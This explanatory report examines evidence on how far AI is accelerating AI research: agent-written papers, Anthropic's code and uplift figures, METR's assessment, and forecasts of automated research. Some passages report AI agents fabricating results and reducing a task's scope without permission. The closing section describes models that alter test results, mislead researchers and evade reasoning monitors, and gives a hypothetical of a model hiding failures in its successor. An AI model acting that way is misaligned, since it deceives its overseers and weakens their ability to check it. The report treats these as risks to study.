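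Two AI judges also scored 202 of the agents' papers and comparable human ones out of ten, without knowing which were which. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, gives the averages:

| Criterion | AI agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
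| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The agents' scores for rigour are probably too high, because the judges rated the text of the papers, and in the same study running the code exposed errors that reading the text did not. The novelty scores differ by less than half a point, which is hard to reconcile with the gap between 20% and 89%. AI judges may score competent but unoriginal work too highly, or they may give most papers similar scores.

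*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) found the same pattern in a much smaller test. Agents chose their own questions, and two AI models, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder, reviewed five finished papers. Argon considered all five good enough for a workshop, but neither model clearly recommended any of them for a main conference. Both gave high marks for correctness and lower ones for novelty. In 19 of 20 reviews, they judged that a reader could partly predict the main answer from the study's design.

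In the shadow evaluations, the agents' research taste seemed to fail after their first ideas. Experts liked those ideas, but the agents could not find good replacements for them. David Africa, who reviewed the Personas paper, said the hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting" as the agent discarded each one. A test of research taste that compares only first ideas would not detect this weakness.

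### A missing ability or a passing one

Two rejected papers are weak evidence of how often AI agents would succeed. Agents that could write an acceptable paper half the time would still have a one in four chance of failing twice in a row. The agents' repeated mistakes are stronger evidence, because models from two companies made many of the same ones.

Kirgis and colleagues plan to test more papers with newer models. The closest thing to a repeat so far is *Into the Unknown* (October 2026), in which Lee, Kim and colleagues asked ten scientists for 15 unpublished research directions that followed from the scientists' own earlier papers. Nine AI agents then tried to write a paper on each. The scientists also set the conditions a good paper had to meet. The agents knew these conditions in advance and had no time limit. Most of the topics were in physics, chemistry and quantum computing rather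 than AI.

None of the 135 papers met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check. Most often, these papers described work the agent had never done or reported numbers that contradicted the agent's own records. Lee and colleagues also found that the agents checked their own work too leniently, rarely abandoned a failing approach, and reduced the scope of the task without permission. Agents in the shadow evaluations were also reluctant to start again.

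Newer models did much better on the integrity check. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of 15 papers, while GPT-5.6 Sol passed on six. Claude Opus 5.5 passed on four, but Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 passed on none. These differences suggest that false reporting may be a temporary problem, though they call for caution because Astra graded all the papers, including its own.

The newer models have not yet shown the same progress in meeting the scientists' full standard. If Astra had a one-in-five chance of meeting it on each problem, it would fail on all 15 less than 4% of the time. But the standard is very strict, since one unmet condition fails the whole paper. With 40 conditions, an agent with a 95% chance of meeting each would meet all of them only about 13% of the time. A model could therefore improve a good deal and still score zero.

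The shadow evaluations also give mixed evidence on whether using the models better would improve their research. Opus 4.8 did noticeably worse in trial runs without extended reasoning. But the agents had money and time left over, and explicit instructions to explore for longer didn't help. After the trial runs, the researchers also asked a stronger model, Claude Fable 5, to improve the agents' scaffold. It made broad changes based on single examples, much as the agents had, and didn't correct the basic problems.

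Training might solve the problem if AI can learn to recognise good research. In the shadow evaluations, AI reviewers found many of the same faults as the human experts, and the agents' main reviewer never accepted a draft. If such reviews are reliable, a developer could train agents' judgement by using the reviews as an automatic score. But Kirgis and colleagues point out that both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. One of the outside AI reviewers recommended accepting early drafts. Training on an unreliable reviewer could teach agents to write papers that look better without being better, and would make the errors described in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* more likely.

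The researchers who studied 936 agents expect stronger models to remove many of the coding and experimental errors, Times Higher Education reports, but they say that original questions still depend on human researchers. That describes the agents they tested and doesn't rule out later models learning to ask such questions.

AI companies may not need research taste for much of their work. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the development of leading models depends on open-ended research and how much on improving scores on known metrics. Weak research taste would limit AI systems much more if progress depends on rare changes, such as the switch to the Transformer, than if it comes from many small, measurable improvements.

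## How much AI has sped up the companies that build it

AI can speed up a company's research long before it can do that research alone, because people can give it the parts it does well and do the rest themselves. The best evidence of a speed-up is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and concluded that it was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before October 2025, mostly because of AI. Other figures come from the companies themselves, and most are for things that are easier to measure than progress, such as lines of code.

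### Code and self-reports

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written over 80% of the code the company merged into its software in May, compared with a few percent at most before February 2025. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Output per engineer had stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. According to Anthropic, it began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models could work on their own for longer.

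Neither number measures research progress. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain in productivity, even though it doesn't reward staff for the number of lines they write.

Employees' estimates of their own uplift have risen quickly too. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's report on the model's abilities and risks, gave a median of 2 for heavy users and a mean above 3, according to *wunan's Shortform*. The later figures come from the Mythos Preview system card and from informal polls on the company's Slack, which The Indian Express describes.

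| Model | Uplift that staff reported |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2 (median), over 3 (mean) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 4 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | about 6 |
| Best internal model, October 2026 | about 12 |

These numbers are not strictly comparable because Anthropic asked different groups in different ways. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR considers the Slack polls very weak evidence, because staff put little effort into their answers and one person's productivity gain is not the same as faster progress for the whole company.

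If the fourfold figure were literally true, according to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, AI assistance would be as valuable to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood considers this very unlikely. The essay guesses, with low confidence, that the uplift is about 1.55x overall and 1.75x for research engineering.

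### METR's developer trial

A randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025 shows how badly people can misjudge how much AI helps them. According to Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast*, sixteen experienced developers chose 246 tasks from their own work on large open-source projects and broke them into pieces of an hour or two. They forecast how long each would take with and without AI, and METR then decided at random whether they could use AI on that task.

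The developers took 19% longer when they could use AI. They believed it had made them 20% faster.

METR tested several reasons the result might be misleading. If the developers had worked extra hard on the tasks without AI to prove a point, the effect should have faded as the novelty wore off, but it didn't. Screen recordings showed that they used AI when it was allowed and rarely when it wasn't. On nearly half the tasks, the developers said they were experimenting with AI. Those who used it as they normally would lost less time, but it still didn't save them any.

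The trial is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The developers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models then but are far behind current ones. They also knew their projects very well, so AI had less to add. METR's later survey of technical workers covers newer models, but its gains of 1.4 to 2 times are again self-reported.

The trial is still a reason to be cautious about those self-reports, because its developers overestimated their speed by a factor of about one and a half. An error of that size could lead developers with no gain to report a 50% gain, but not, by itself, a twelvefold one.

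### What eight times as much code implies

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out researchers' uplift from the amount of code, without relying on anyone's impressions. By uplift he means how much faster a researcher would have to work at everything to match the help that AI gives her. Suppose that before AI she spent half her time coding and the other half reading, thinking, designing experiments and talking to colleagues. AI now lets her produce eight times as much code but doesn't help with the rest. In the simplest economic model, each kind of output counts in proportion to the time it used to take, so

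uplift = 8^½ × 1^½ ≈ 2.8

This assumes that the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is exactly one. Let σ be the elasticity and *h* the number of times more code she writes per hour. The general formula is

uplift = (½ + ½ × *h*^(σ − 1))^(1/(σ − 1))

Outsiders know neither σ nor *h*. But a researcher who wants to make as much progress as possible will change how she divides her time as coding gets faster, and her total code output depends on both her speed and her time. Only some combinations produce eight times as much code:

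| Elasticity | Code per hour | Share of time now spent coding | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 |

If the elasticity is low, more code is of little use without more of the other work, so she shifts time away from coding and can produce eight times as much code only if AI makes her extremely fast at it. If the elasticity is high, code can replace much of the other work, so she spends most of her day coding and needs a smaller gain in speed to reach the same output. A lower elasticity therefore implies a larger speedup on a smaller share of her time. These two effects nearly cancel, so the uplift hardly depends on the elasticity.

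The result also bears on the strict limit to partial automation, which assumes that research needs its tasks in fixed proportions. If code and other work had to stay in fixed proportion, even infinitely fast coding would free only the half of her time that she used to spend on it. She could then double her other work, which would need only twice as much code. Code output could rise eightfold only if much of the new code contributed nothing.

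That exception is the main weakness of the argument. AI may write more lines to do the same job. Among the ten developers in METR's trial who worked both with and without AI, tasks done with AI produced 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines as tasks done without it. If a middle value of 1.8 applied at Anthropic, real output would have grown about 4.4-fold and the uplift would be 2.1. Staff may also use AI to write code of too little value to write by hand. If AI wrote 1.5 times as many lines for each job, and half the code left after correcting for that were useless, the uplift would fall to about 1.6.

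Kwa answers that longer code can't explain most of the recent rise. Anthropic's output per contributor was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code, and reached 8 times by the second quarter of 2026. He puts the uplift from coding agents at around 2.5, though some of his colleagues disagree. The calculation covers only AI's help with code, so the full uplift could be higher.

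A company's progress depends on both its researchers and its computing power. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggests that the speed of research may be proportional to labour raised to the power 0.55, multiplied by compute raised to the power 0.45. Under this formula, if compute is unchanged, a labour uplift of 2.8 makes research about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes an uplift of 3.5. A company could therefore produce eight times as much code and still progress less than twice as fast.

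### Research that Claude "leads"

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research that Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the main part of the work under human supervision. The share rose from below 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate who led each piece of work, so the index depends on the accuracy of those ratings.

The index measures automation, which can rise quickly without much effect on speed. If the 26% corresponded to the same share of people's former working time, and AI did that work instantly but helped with nothing else, research would go at most 1.35 times as fast. The real gain could be larger, because Claude also assists with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time.

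OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that by its own measurements it had built an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. According to Help Net Security, the agents needed human intervention in over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. The announcement is thus mainly about how long a task its agents can do, and an agent that needs help may still save a researcher much of the day.

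Anthropic has also published estimates of how much AI speeds up its research as a whole, which are much lower than its employees' estimates of their own speedup. In April 2026, the Mythos Preview system card described the effect as "well short of" a lasting doubling in speed, with most of the gain in engineering and less in research judgement. By September, the Opus 5.5 system card estimated a speedup of at least 1.5 times, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Outsiders could not check these figures against Anthropic's data until the company gave METR access.

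### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The company gave them benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and headcount, records of algorithmic efficiency, and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 employees. METR took no payment (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026), but Anthropic gave the team free use of its models for the work.

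The interviews excluded some sensitive topics, and Anthropic withheld a few pieces of information. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR also did not have unrestricted access to the company's systems or its unreleased models.

The main measurement comes from METR, which compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025 on the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redraws METR's chart and gives the recent trend as 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15 points a year.

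The confidence interval covers the scatter of the scores around the trend, but the answer also depends on how METR analysed them. Across a range of reasonable choices, the estimate runs from 1.1 to 2.9. Some of the alternatives are informative on their own:

| What the estimate uses | Recent rate relative to earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest internal ones | 1.9 |
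| Anthropic's models, without the newest internal ones | 1.7 |
| A jump at Claude Mythos, then a steeper trend | 1.6 |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 |

The figure of 1.7 comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure is higher because it also includes models that finished training between July and October. Mowshowitz concedes that someone looking only at the public models could argue that Mythos was a single large step and that progress otherwise continued at the old rate. This matters because a single step could come from a one-time move to a larger kind of model, while a steeper trend keeps producing larger gains.

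The internal models are evidence against a step alone, but dprkay finds that a step combined with a trend 1.63 times as steep also fits METR's data quite well. He also suspects that two of the internal entries are different versions of publicly available models. If so, the recent trend is based on fewer separate models than appear on the chart.

METR offers two explanations for why the estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from other companies. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models are. The data don't show which is right. METR examined only Anthropic's speedup, so its main finding doesn't show whether OpenAI or Google has sped up by a similar amount.

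The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline, and METR warns that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal pace had been 20 points a year instead of 15, 29 points a year would be a 1.45-fold acceleration. The AECI also consists mainly of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may have improved less at other tasks. On the other hand, some growth rates seem to have risen further in recent months, and the AECI has sometimes understated gains in real-world usefulness.

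METR finally judged that progress on well-specified tasks was probably around twice as fast, though 1.3 or 3 times would not be surprising. Most of the project's staff hold this view, but there is disagreement among them. Better tests may not narrow the range soon. Later in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported from METR's evaluations of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

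### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR is confident that more chips, the obvious alternative explanation, did not cause the speedup, because Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster. Compute did keep growing, though, and contributed to the progress as it had before. The finding is therefore not a test of self-sustaining acceleration, which assumes fixed inputs.

In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez lists other possible causes of the acceleration, such as a burst of hiring, a new store of data or a research breakthrough. Any of these might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It expects this share to have grown, and thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

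This fits the length of a development cycle, since models released in autumn 2025 can't have contributed much to the steeper trend that began that October.

The 80% estimate also fits Kwa's analysis better than it fits the employees' reports. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, it alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Under Greenblatt's rule, that speedup requires an uplift of about 2.7 per researcher, close to the 2.5 to 2.8 that Kwa derived from code. An uplift of 12 would have made progress nearly four times as fast, well above METR's range. The agreement with Kwa is only approximate, because the exponents are uncertain and research may have become harder over the same year.

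People remained in charge of the work. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting them. They also described early signs that AI might soon make major contributions to training by itself, the Associated Press reported. If METR is right, Anthropic doubled its pace of research without coming close to full automation, and further automation could increase that pace.

METR saw no shortage of compute, data or ideas that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. But it has little confidence in this conclusion, and its understanding of the possible shortages changed several times as it got new information. A year is also too short to test the argument that ideas gradually get harder to find.

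The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes that METR's own team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. They had good reason for doubt. If returns to research diminish and progress depends heavily on compute, doubling the pace without faster growth in compute requires a very large increase in some other input. That input may be AI labour, which Anthropic can add far faster than it can hire people.

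### The redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from what METR published. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative but kept the conclusions. Anthropic said it wanted to protect confidential information that could help other developers speed up.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He called the missing details commercially sensitive and said publishing them could give others a "roadmap" for going faster. In the same statement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI's exact effect was hard to determine.

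The public can examine the benchmark trend and dispute how to fit it, as dprkay did, but can't see much of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate or the search for shortages. METR acknowledges that readers have to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Seeing all the evidence would not remove the doubt, because much of it had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them.

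McCandlish promised on 5 November that in the following weeks Anthropic would publish its own analysis of how fast its AI is progressing. The analysis could settle some of these questions if it included the records of algorithmic efficiency and the growth of each research input.

### The August risk report

METR's access also let it check Anthropic's earlier public claims. The company's second risk report, published on 14 August 2026, rated the danger from automated research as low. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) says Anthropic was less confident in this rating than before because its best task-based tests had become too easy for the models. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had sped up its research significantly but had not yet doubled its speed.

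A private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version. It considered "roughly two" more informative than "less than two", and concluded that the public report understated the acceleration.

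The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in any of these estimates, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy uses a doubling as a warning threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic later told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic has already met it. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

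METR had also criticized the previous risk report, from February. In a May review, METR (2026) objected that Anthropic had drawn conclusions from a survey with a small sample, poorly framed questions and too few answer options, and had counted a missing response as a no. METR also warned that Anthropic was overlooking the possibility of a large acceleration before full automation, which is close to what METR's own staff found six months later. METR still accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, because other evidence supported it.

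### Naam's case against an explosion

Naam, a futurist and science fiction writer, published his sceptical analysis in late September, six weeks before METR's. He accepted that AI was helping to improve AI and expected very rapid progress. But he saw no signs of acceleration in the available data, and he calculated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times as strong just to sustain itself.

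METR's findings count against the first of these claims, at least for Anthropic. Naam had only public data, and the acceleration is much easier to see when the unreleased models are included. But the data on public models can be read in more than one way, and the estimate for all developers is only 1.4. Naam also argues that there is no *runaway* acceleration, and METR's findings don't contradict that.

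Naam's estimate of the feedback's strength is lower than the main estimate from Cunningham and colleagues, whose figures imply that the feedback needed to be about 1.7 times as strong. But if their 9% gain per ECI point is replaced with the 2 to 4% from METR's survey of technical workers, the feedback would have to be roughly four to eight times as strong, which is close to Naam's range. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much AI helps researchers.

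A doubled pace doesn't show which estimate is better. In under two years, Anthropic's staff went from modest use of AI to having it write most of their code. A change like that could double the pace even with weak feedback, but the gain would stop growing once AI was doing all the work it could.

Naam's other arguments hold up well. He expects impressive AI numbers to translate into much smaller gains in real research, and this fits Anthropic's figures, where eight times as much code corresponds to perhaps 2.8 times as much work per researcher and an even smaller gain for the company. He thinks real research is harder than benchmarks, and METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. He also argues that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, so companies may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. If so, part of AI's contribution at Anthropic went into offsetting harder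 problems and is not included in the 1.9 figure.

As at Tarn, another year of scores should help distinguish a one-time speed-up from a continuing one. If Anthropic's index keeps rising by about 29 points a year, the feedback is probably as weak as Naam thinks. If it rises much faster while staff and computing power grow no faster than before, he is probably wrong.

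## What researchers and forecasters expect

Anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion is forecasting that AI will take over AI research by some date, that progress will then accelerate, and that the acceleration will be large. A single date or percentage usually covers only one of these forecasts.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four used to work at one, nine were academics, and five came from other companies and nonprofits. Field and colleagues found people through papers, conference workshops and personal contacts, and asked participants to suggest others who might disagree with them. They invited 182 people in total.

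Seventeen participants described a similar progression, in which AI becomes very good at coding, then handles parts of research, and finally carries out whole projects. They disagreed about how difficult this would be. Most of those at the companies thought steady improvement would be enough, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough could overcome.

Only two of the 25 participants clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but technical doubts about explosive growth came up in 16 interviews. This means many researchers who accept automation are unsure what would follow. Eleven participants named computing power as a possible limit, and five named data. Fifteen distinguished coming up with research ideas from carrying them out, and they often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI would produce plenty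 of ideas but struggle to tell the good ones from the bad.

Company researchers said they had seen argument after argument against rapid progress turn out to be wrong. Academics described a sceptical culture in which anyone who talks about an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Both groups have reasons to be biased. Companies attract people who already believe in rapid progress, and they need to impress investors, while academics remember decades of broken promises about AI.

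The study is a better guide to the arguments than to how many researchers hold each view. The sample was not random, one person devised the categories, and Claude sorted participants into the groups shown in the charts. The interviews also took place just before October 2025, and METR found faster progress at Anthropic after that point.

### AI Impacts' surveys

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed far more people since 2016. It asks about high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. It also asks some respondents to judge a version of Good's argument: if AI does nearly all research and development, the feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years.

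*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median respondent in 2016, 2022 and 2023 gave the argument for an intelligence explosion a 41–60% chance of being broadly correct. Respondents disagreed widely. In the 2016 results, published in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 21% put the chance at about even, and 50% thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. A slightly more sceptical sample would have moved the 2016 median down to "unlikely".

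Respondents were more doubtful about a sudden change. Their median estimate was a 20% chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster two years after high-level machine intelligence arrives, and an 80% chance after 30 years. They gave a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than people after two years.

These medians were the same in all three surveys, although the expected date of high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 to 2047 over the same period. The 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues had 2,778 respondents, but only about 300 answered each question about an intelligence explosion.

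AI Impacts ran a fourth survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the 1,580 respondents moved the date earlier again, to 2042. AI Impacts thinks the sample probably includes too few researchers from leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences and in the journal it recruits from.

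### Dates for automated research

The AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario, makes some of the most detailed forecasts. The scenario placed an intelligence explosion in 2027. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast was already 2028 when the scenario came out, though he still thought 2027 was the single most likely year.

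The group's later model forecasts when a company will have an automated coder, an AI system so useful that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the model uses METR's time horizons to estimate how much computing power, adjusted for better algorithms, such a system would need. The forecast therefore assumes that success on METR's long tasks is a good predictor of success in a company's own work.

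AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) put full coding automation about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. A major reason was that the group now expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. By August 2026, the group had moved its forecasts slightly earlier.

METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled was direct evidence against the assumption behind the December delay. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Quickly, There's No Time* quotes the group's response. Eli Lifland, one of its forecasters, moved his median forecast for a superhuman AI researcher, able to take over all of AI research, from about 2030 to 2027. The group's other forecasters also expect one in 2027, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development. They give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Kokotajlo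 had previously given only about a 4% chance that trends would accelerate as much as they did.

In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a roughly 60% chance that an AI system would build its successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Chan and colleagues, who include Clark, cite tentative extrapolations in which AI automates months-long research projects by mid-2028. These extrapolations assume that recent trends continue. A system that can finish such projects may still need people to choose them.

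*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that frontier AI companies expect a complete "handoff" in 2027 or 2028, in which AI agents would develop their successors without human direction, work, review or approval. Whether this happens by then depends on what the companies allow as well as on what AI can do.

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel expects a much longer wait. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert predicted artificial general intelligence (AGI) in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) predicted it in 2047. Both forecasts are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100. The institute's definition requires AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

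Panelists also had to predict whether most of the panel would agree that AGI existed. Someone who expected AGI in 2035, but thought colleagues would take years to agree, would give a later date. The discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* shows how easily readers can misunderstand such questions. In one case, experts expected on average that 23% of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a rapid scenario. This is a forecast of the panel's opinion, not a 23% chance of rapid progress.

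### How much progress could fit into a year

Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated the size of an intelligence explosion in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025). They gave about a 60% chance that AI, once it had automated its own research, would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

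A year of progress here means a year at AI's recent pace, which came from more chips as well as better software. In Davidson and Houlden's model the number of chips stays the same, so better software has to produce all of the progress. Their result depends on the initial speed-up, the return to research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They had to guess much of this.

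Their 60% also applies only if automation happens. Someone who accepted both this figure and Clark's would estimate a 36% chance (0.6 × 0.6) of full automation by the end of 2028, followed by more than three years of progress in one year.

Chan and colleagues calculate that progress would become ten times as fast as today within about a year and a half if the return to research stayed at the central estimates from three fields of AI, between 1.2 and 1.9, and nothing else ran short. The result depends heavily on both conditions, and either might not hold, because estimates of the return range well below 1 and several inputs could run short.

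These figures are consistent with the 20% chance that AI Impacts' respondents gave to much faster progress within two years, although they look far more dramatic. AI Impacts asked about technology throughout the world, while Davidson and Houlden forecast progress in AI alone. AI could make ten years of progress in one year while drug trials and factory construction still took about as long as they do now.

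### Why the dates are decades apart

Many of the forecasts are for different events. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, for example, Scott Alexander, who helped write *AI 2027*, defines AGI as AI that can do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. More demanding definitions tend to have later dates, although the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a later date than AI Impacts' respondents did for a less demanding one:

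| Forecast | What AI must be able to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Take over all of AI research | 2027 |
| Clark | Build its successor without people | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Alexander | 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 50% by 2034 |
| AI Impacts, 2024 survey | Every task, better and more cheaply than people | 50% by 2042 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | Outperform strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 |
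| AI Impacts, 2024 survey | Every occupation | 50% by 2098 |

A computer can check much of AI research, so AI could take over that research long before it could do every other job. The dates in 2027 and 2050 could therefore both be right.

Definitions don't fully explain the differences between forecasts, though. Machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should also be able to do every occupation, yet AI Impacts' respondents put the two 56 years apart. According to Portfolio, AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. Respondents may be answering each question from a rough impression, in which case neither date deserves much confidence. A Cybernews poll had a similar problem. It asked 103 researchers in October 2026 when AI would improve itself recursively with little human help, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports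 that 26% thought it already did. Those respondents may have been thinking of today's coding assistants.

Forecasters disagree partly about bottlenecks. Anyone who expects research taste to improve with training, as coding did, will expect full automation soon after the automated coder. Someone who thinks it needs a breakthrough can accept every benchmark result and still expect to wait decades. Compute matters more for what happens after automation. Alexander writes that nobody knows how progress behaves when research talent greatly exceeds the available compute, and that it could "fizzle out completely" or "go vertical". Genewein and colleagues also think it is unknown when such limits would slow the feedback. They add that current methods could reach their natural limits by the end of the decade, before AI takes over research.

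Forecasters also have access to different information. Pistillo and colleagues observe that companies publish information about automation voluntarily and irregularly, each using its own measures. Of the 20 interviewees who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half expected companies to keep models capable of AI research for internal use, which would leave outsiders with even less information.

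METR's study is the best available test of how much this hidden information matters. When its staff saw Anthropic's data, they found an acceleration they had not expected. METR's staff had no investors to impress, so incentives can't be the only reason company employees are optimistic. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, so forecasters who changed their dates afterwards were mostly relying on METR's conclusions.

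The AI Futures Project's revision also goes further than a doubled pace alone would justify. Halving the time from November 2026 to 2030 moves the date only to 2028. To reach 2027, the forecasters must also expect progress to keep speeding up or think that less of it is needed. They cite evidence besides METR's report. METR considered speed-ups of 1.3 or 3 times plausible, so the right correction is uncertain.

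Small differences in acceleration greatly change how long it takes to automate research. Suppose Tarn, the invented company, needs 80 more index points to automate its research and gains 20 this year. It will need four years if it gains 20 every year, but only about two years and three months if the yearly gain keeps doubling.

Mowshowitz thinks forecasters are right to move their dates earlier, but that some people are overreacting. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. If nobody slows development, he would be surprised, but not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also thinks forecasters should have revised their dates months earlier, because Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.

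## Whether people will stay in the process by choice

Companies could choose to keep people in AI research even after AI can do it alone, though many forecasts of full automation assume they will hand it over soon after that point. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* said its measurements of automation should not be taken "as an intention to pursue full RSI" (recursive self-improvement). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, have written in a post that people's long-term role will include "deciding what is worth doing". But the same post lists building an automated AI researcher among the company's core goals, as TokenFeed's *OpenAI discovers humans are in fact worth keeping around* points out.

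### Reasons to keep people involved

A model that helps build its successor can pass on its faults. In a system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI says a model could do this by altering test results, producing unsuitable training data, putting security holes in research software, or misleading researchers about an experiment. Such work might look ordinary and do no immediate harm, but later models would depend on it.

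Suppose a model at Tarn, the invented company, tends to hide its failures, and Tarn uses it to write both the training data and the honesty test for the next model. The successor may learn from the data to hide failures too, and the test may not detect it. The successor then writes the test for the model after that. This could happen without any intention to deceive. A person who writes a separate test might find the fault, but only if they still understand the models well enough to know what to look for.

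Chan and colleagues expect people to lose some of that understanding. As people do less of the research, they have fewer chances to notice problems and less of the expertise needed to fix them. AI could do some of the checking, but nobody yet knows how to make such checks reliable, and recent models have become harder to oversee. According to the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra is better in some tests than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. It also shows more signs of recognising when it is being tested.

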